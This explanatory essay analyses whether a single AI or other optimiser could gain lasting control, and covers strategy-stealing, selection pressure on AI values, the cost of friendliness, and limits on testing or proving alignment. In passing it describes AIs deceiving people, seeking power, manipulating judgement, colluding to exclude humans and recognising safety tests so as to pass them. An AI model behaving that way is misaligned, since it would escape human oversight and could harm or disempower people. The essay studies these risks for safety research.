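A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would become much easier once AIs did the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. With a head start of years, or perhaps only months, even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. This assumes that the AIs don't leak the secrets and that hackers can't reach them. Other countries could also still inspect the leader's exports, so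 secrecy would protect software better than machines.

A company would find outgrowing the world harder, because it would start with few physical assets. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, machines and other equipment, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its equipment doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates that equipment would double only about once a year after AI first matched people at all kinds of work. At that rate, catching up would take nearly nine years even if the rest of the world added no equipment, which would give competitors time to break the monopoly and governments time to intervene. In a later note, Forethought says that faster doubling now seems more plausible, and so does the company's success, because AI might improve far beyond human level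 before the race to build equipment began.

Premise 5 is therefore plausible for a leader that can keep its discoveries private, prevent rivals from combining and avoid attack, but growth alone doesn't guarantee any of these. The leader might need to meet these conditions only for a time. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space, and a country that temporarily had 90% of the world's output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources. Even if other countries later caught up in technology, they would have only the remaining tenth.

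## What the results imply for friendly outcomes

The future could go well or badly whether or not one optimiser can gain control. For example, a country that owned 90% of the solar system could use it to help everyone or only itself.

### If one optimiser can gain control

A friendly optimiser in control could stop anyone from building a hostile rival, end arms races and keep the worst weapons out of use. An unfriendly one could permanently end human influence. Nobody could overrule either of them, so the goals of the first optimiser to gain control would determine the outcome.

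A dominant optimiser could do lasting damage even if its goals weren't hostile. If one of the slave-trading empires of 1700 had gained permanent control of the world, it might never have abolished slavery. An optimiser that could revise its values as people learned more would be safer than one that fixed them when it won.

The race to be first leaves less time for work on the machine's goals. Suppose a project is six months ahead of a careless rival. It can take three months to make sure that its machine is friendly and still finish first, but if it takes nine, the rival will finish first. Once a friendly optimiser has won, this pressure disappears, because it has no competitors left and can devote as many resources as it likes to human welfare.

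### If no optimiser can gain control

A mistake in one optimiser's goals need not be final if its rivals can resist that optimiser. Wu argues that this makes several competing AIs safer for people than a single one. If one AI tried to exterminate humanity, others might interfere because they expected the extermination to help their opponent more than themselves. But this protects people only while at least one powerful AI has a reason to obstruct the rest, and as Yudkowsky points out, AIs could agree among themselves to exclude humans.

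The drawback is that a friendly optimiser can't suppress harmful rivals either. Correcting mistakes works only if someone survives to correct them. If many independent powers could each cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, and the combined chance is 1% a year, the chance that one happens within a century is about 63%.

Whether a single winner or a world of rivals is better depends partly on what people want from the future. Suppose that a single winner would have a 30% chance of being friendly, whereas in a world of rivals friendly optimisers would hold 40% of all resources. Someone who values the future in proportion to the resources put to good use would prefer the rivals. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive in comfort would prefer them even more strongly, since a small fraction of the solar system would be enough for that. Both assume, however, that the 40% won't shrink.

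### Selection against human values

The chance of a friendly outcome might shrink if competition favours optimisers that drop human values. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considers what could happen if evolution continued with nobody directing it. He imagines copies of human minds running on computers, called uploads, that can hand over mental tasks to specialised programs. An upload that handed over everything might be more efficient than one that kept time for friendship or music, but it might no longer be conscious. If the efficient ones multiplied faster, the economy could go on growing with nobody left to enjoy it. Bostrom argues that preventing this would require a singleton (a single decision-maker at the highest level) able to control evolution.

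Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies similar reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems already meet all three conditions, because developers build many different systems, base new versions on old ones, and copy the successful ones more often. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that act without waiting for people, and eventually ones that deceive people and seek power.

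The conclusion depends on who selects. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, which are far friendlier to people, by deciding which animals could reproduce. As long as customers, developers and governments decide which AI systems to copy, they could favour friendly ones in the same way. But they can select only for what they notice, and a company under pressure may choose the system that earns the most.

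Ruthlessness doesn't always spread. Extortioners beat every cooperator they met in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but did badly once they mostly met each other. Friendly optimisers that trust one another could gain from trade that ruthless ones miss. But even a small group of ruthless optimisers could become dominant if it kept growing faster than everyone else.

### Copying an unfriendly optimiser's strategy

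Most theorems about contests hold whatever the players want. If a friendly and an unfriendly player swapped goals before a game of matching pennies, the value of the game would stay the same. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect an unfriendly optimiser to beat a friendly one of equal ability.

For the same reason, results showing that the weak can protect themselves, such as those on encryption, aren't always good news. A small hostile program could hide on one computer picked at random from a million, and a far more capable friendly optimiser might have to search them one by one.

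Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, sees this equality as a reason for hope. He assumes that whatever an unfriendly AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could gain similar influence by analogous means. The influence must be "flexible", meaning that people can decide later what to use it for. Under this assumption, if unfriendly AIs began with 1% of the world's resources and people with 99%, people could hope to end up with about 99% of the influence.

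The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could place a token anywhere and then follow that strategy as if she had moved second. The extra token wouldn't hurt her, because extra tokens never do in Hex. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't show how the first player should play, but Christiano's hope requires people to carry out the copied strategy.

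He bases the assumption on a result by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players divide a fixed total of 1. The game is symmetric if each player's share depends on what the players do and not on who they are. Taylor proves that in a symmetric unit-sum game, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total if it knows how the other players choose their actions.

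For example, suppose ten players include two unfriendly ones who coordinate their moves. The eight friendly players have four-fifths of the places, so k is 5. They can proceed as follows:

1. They divide into four pairs.
2. Each pair chooses its actions at random, with the same probabilities as the unfriendly pair.
3. All five pairs are now in the same position, so by symmetry each expects the same share, which must be one-fifth.
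4. The friendly players together expect four-fifths.

The four friendly pairs don't have to coordinate with one another, so the proof doesn't depend on a large alliance keeping a secret, which would be harder for it than for a small one.

A simple majority can't always get its proportional share. Suppose five people each start with $1 and choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group gives up their dollar, and the smaller group divides all the money equally. Two of the five are allies, and one chooses red while the other chooses blue. If the other three all choose the same colour, they lose everything. If they split two to one, the smaller group is one of them and one ally, who get $2.50 each. The three are 60% of the players but can't get more than half of the money. This agrees with Taylor's theorem, which guarantees them only half because 60% is less than two-thirds.

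In other games, a majority can take nearly everything. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on a number chosen at random, it can expect at least 99.9% of the prize. Friendly optimisers in a minority therefore have no general guarantee of even a small share.

Real contests also break the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes a unit-sum game, where the total payoff is fixed, but a war can leave everyone with less. It also assumes symmetry, which rules out a more capable player, the case that matters most for domination. Finally, the coalition has to know the other side's strategy, and an opponent with good encryption may be able to hide it. Taylor adds that the best way to gain resources depends on a player's circumstances, such as location. A strategy that works for a data centre in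 Texas may be useless to a farmer in Kenya, and she leaves open how to translate a strategy from one player's circumstances to another's.

### Where strategy-stealing fails

Christiano doesn't claim that the assumption is exactly true, and he lists ways it could fail:

- People may not know how to make a friendly AI that is as capable as an unfriendly one.
- Human values may drift from one generation to the next. Christiano also expects other problems like AI alignment, the task of giving an AI the goals its makers intend.
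- People are fragile. A machine could survive a pandemic that killed everyone, so it could use weapons that people can't safely copy.
- An AI might manipulate people or damage their judgement, and some goals may be easier to argue for than others.
- An AI that cares little about the damage from a war could threaten one to get a better bargain.
- An AI might take reckless gambles that people would refuse.
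- AIs with the same goals could act together more easily than people can.
- Strange possibilities involving simulated worlds might affect what an AI decides to do.
- People want other things besides long-run influence, such as comfort now.

In the comments, he added that some people might hand their resources to an unfriendly AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, even if others had learned how to make AI friendly.

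Holding a large majority of resources helps with several of these problems. People who hold 99% of resources can use some of them for vaccines, shelters and checking suspicious messages. But this majority may not help much against an opponent willing to ruin the planet, because 99% of a ruined planet may be worth very little to people.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a more basic objection. An AI that accepts correction has to respect its user's wishes, including mistaken ones. If an unfriendly AI were following a subtle plan for gaining influence, a user who couldn't understand the plan might stop their own AI from copying it. Christiano replied that users don't have to give detailed orders, such as to start a car company. They could ask the AI to acquire flexible influence and keep them in control of it. This reduces the problem, but the user then has to trust the AI's judgement about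 what counts as staying in control.

Wei Dai also suggested treating the assumption as a goal to work towards. If that goal is out of reach, he thought it might make more sense to seek a lead large enough to stop anyone from building unfriendly AIs, or to persuade governments to do so together. Both alternatives amount to creating something like a singleton.

### The cost of friendliness

An optimiser may give up some competitive performance by respecting human values. It might wait for people to approve its plans, turn down profitable frauds, or spend money on welfare instead of reinvesting it as a rival would. If this lowers its annual growth rate by c, then by the same growth rule as before, it will have e^(−ct) times the resources of an otherwise equal rival after t years. It will have half the rival's resources after ln 2 ÷ c years, which is about 69 years if its growth is one percentage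 point slower.

| Slower growth (percentage points a year) | Years until relative resources halve | Relative resources after a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 693 | 90% |
| 1 | 69 | 37% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 0.005% |

The length of the competition matters as much as the size of the handicap. A handicap of one percentage point takes away only about 10% in the first ten years, which a friendly optimiser with a modest lead could easily absorb. Over a thousand years, it would leave almost nothing.

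A one-time loss of resources does less harm than a recurring one if growth is steady. An optimiser that gives up a tenth of its resources at the start stays at 90% of its rival's level. But if growth speeds up with size, as in Forethought's model of an economy run by AI, the gap keeps widening. A small delay for safety could then decide the outcome, unless the slower side can copy or trade with its rival.

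Some kinds of friendliness may not slow an optimiser's growth, and may even speed it up. Customers and allies prefer partners who keep their promises, and people may give a machine they trust access to money and equipment that they would refuse to others. By the same formula, a friendly optimiser that grew one percentage point a year faster than its rivals because of this trust would double its resources relative to theirs in 69 years.

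A patient optimiser can also postpone the parts of its goal that use the most resources. The researcher Carl Shulman illustrated this with two civilisations spreading through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people living rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast, because they can wait until they have reached the most distant accessible galaxies before using their resources for welfare.

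Each of their probes has to carry instructions to do this eventually. The probes already need an enormous amount of information for navigation and manufacturing, so the extra instructions might increase it by one part in a billion. Most of a probe's mass is fuel and machinery, so the effect on speed could be as small as one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which is much less than the difference luck would make.

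The handicap is too small to matter before the race ends, because the universe is expanding and only galaxies within a few billion light years can be reached. Without that limit, even a handicap this small would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. Shulman also expects computers to preserve their instructions much better than living things preserve their genes, because computers can compare copies and correct errors.

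This is a strong argument about one kind of competition, but it assumes that a civilisation can still defend what it has claimed once it stops expanding and starts using its resources for welfare. If defence takes as many resources as the attackers have, the civilisation can never make that switch. Error correction can prevent accidental changes to goals, but it can't stop a developer from changing them deliberately to win a contract. During the early competition on Earth, people need food, health and some say in decisions immediately, so a friendly optimiser can't postpone all welfare until later.

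### Searching for a friendly optimiser

Even a kind of friendliness that takes few resources helps only if someone can build it. Finding a friendly optimiser is itself a search, with possible machines as the search space and the quality of the resulting future as the objective function. Only a small fraction of those machines may be friendly, because human values have many parts and leaving out one can spoil the result.

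Suppose the traveller asks a machine to pack her suitcase but forgets to count the passport as useful. A packer who tosses a coin for each item will still include it half the time, but an excellent optimiser will leave it out whenever its weight could go to something she did count. The better the machine follows her incomplete rule, the more likely she is to miss her holiday.

Developers don't choose an AI's goals blindly. They can train systems on human writing and judgements, and the no-free-lunch theorem rules out doing better than blind search only when nothing is known about where good answers lie. If a good future depended on 100 separate yes-or-no choices about those goals, and every one had to be right, a blind draw would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of success, which makes it a 100-bit target. But some mistakes would matter much less than others, so far more combinations of choices may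 lead to a good future than this calculation assumes.

Checking a candidate is harder, because nobody can observe the long-run future before releasing the candidate. Suppose one machine in 1,000 is friendly, and every friendly machine passes a test, but so do 1% of the unfriendly ones. About 11 of the 1,000 machines pass, so a machine that passes has about a 9% chance of being friendly. Passing a second test of the same quality would raise that chance to about 91%, but only if the two tests' errors were independent. They may not be, because a machine clever enough to recognise one test might well recognise the other.

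### How much communication alignment needs

A machine might avoid mistakes by asking people what they want. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies how many messages this would take. In its model, a person and an AI start with different beliefs about a task and exchange messages until, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates of how good the outcome will be (on a scale from 0 to 1) differ by at most ε.

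If they began with the same prior, earlier work by Scott Aaronson showed that they would need roughly 1 ÷ (δε²) messages, however complicated the task. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000, ignoring a constant factor. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior, because people and AIs won't generally have one. If D is the number of possible states of the task, his protocol reaches agreement after a number of messages proportional to at most:

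D + 1 ÷ (ε²δ²)

The second term is 10,000 in this example, but D can be enormous. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2^100 states, or about 10^30. Adding people and tasks makes matters worse. For M tasks and N participants, the bound becomes:

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ ÷ (ε²δ²)

Going from 2 participants to 20 multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by ten million.

These formulas are upper bounds on the number of messages needed, and a better protocol might need fewer. Nayebi also gives a lower bound for every protocol in his model. Under any of them, the number of messages needed grows as the number of tasks or participants becomes exponentially large, even if everyone is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Limited computing power and unclear messages add further exponential delays.

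The lower bound is a good reason to doubt that anyone could build an AI that agrees with everybody about everything. People don't need that much agreement to live well together. Most human preferences also have structure that makes them shorter to describe, as the traveller's rule for scoring her packings does. Nayebi looks for conditions that keep the number of states manageable.

His results also offer only limited hope, because his model assumes that the AI wants to cooperate. An unfriendly AI could come to agree with people about what would be good for them and still do something else.

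### Why no test works on every program

If communication can't guarantee that a machine is friendly, people might try to test the finished machine. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no test can work on every possible AI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, published in 1953. Under the theorem, no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

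The proof uses Alan Turing's discovery that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect test for harmful programs. To find out whether some program Q ever stops, they could write a new program in two steps:

1. Run Q in isolation, where it can't affect anything.
2. If Q stops, do something harmful.

The new program is harmful exactly when Q stops. A perfect test for harm could therefore be used to determine whether Q stops, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

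*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to machines that rewrite themselves. There is no general way to determine from a machine's safety today whether it will still be safe after its next change. The paper also argues that appointing another AI as supervisor doesn't help, since a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

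Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, develops a separate theory of machines' traits, such as being moral or contained, and finds that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to all of them. Deciding whether an arbitrary machine has such a trait is therefore not necessarily impossible, though this result doesn't itself provide a test.

The theorem would not be a reason to give up hope even if it applied to every trait that people care about. It rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, but a test could still be useful if it returned "don't know" for most of them. Someone choosing an AI could reject any machine that got that result.

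### Building a system with known properties

Developers can also choose which program to write. Although no method can decide for every program whether it always produces even numbers, a program that doubles a whole number and prints the result does, and its author knows this because she built it that way.

The same approach works for some much larger programs. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The code is about 8,700 lines of C. Fox thinks similar proofs may be possible for certain AI designs and certain wishes, such as being able to turn a system off.

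Melo and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should build alignment into an AI's architecture, including a guarantee that it always stops after a finite number of steps. This guarantee is easy to build, because a counter can end the program after a million steps. It removes one obstacle to analysis, but the program can still do a great deal of harm before it stops.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that such limits allow us to check only one fixed machine at a time, and that even this check can take an impractical amount of work. He thinks lasting guarantees are available only for narrow machines that no longer change in ways that affect their behaviour. However, a developer could require every change to come with a proof that the new version will keep both the safety property and the proof requirement. If the first version is safe and the proof system is sound, every later version is safe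 too.

A short, simple program can check such proofs, even if they are large and finding them takes a very capable AI. This also weakens the argument about endless supervisors, since the checker doesn't need to be intelligent. Kurt Gödel showed that no system of this kind can prove its own soundness, so people would still have to trust the checker for other reasons.

None of this yields a friendly AI yet. Today's large AI models consist of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and nobody can work out a model's goals from those numbers. Proving that an AI is friendly would also require an exact definition of a good future, which nobody has written. A machine could satisfy a flawed definition perfectly without bringing about a good future.

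Requiring proofs would put a friendly optimiser at a further disadvantage, because it would have to reject every improvement it couldn't prove safe, including many that are safe. An unfriendly optimiser that aims to pass its goals on to its successors has the same problem. It must either accept only the changes it understands, which slows it down too, or risk building a successor that works against it. An optimiser that doesn't aim to pass on its goals avoids this problem, so it may be the kind that spreads fastest.
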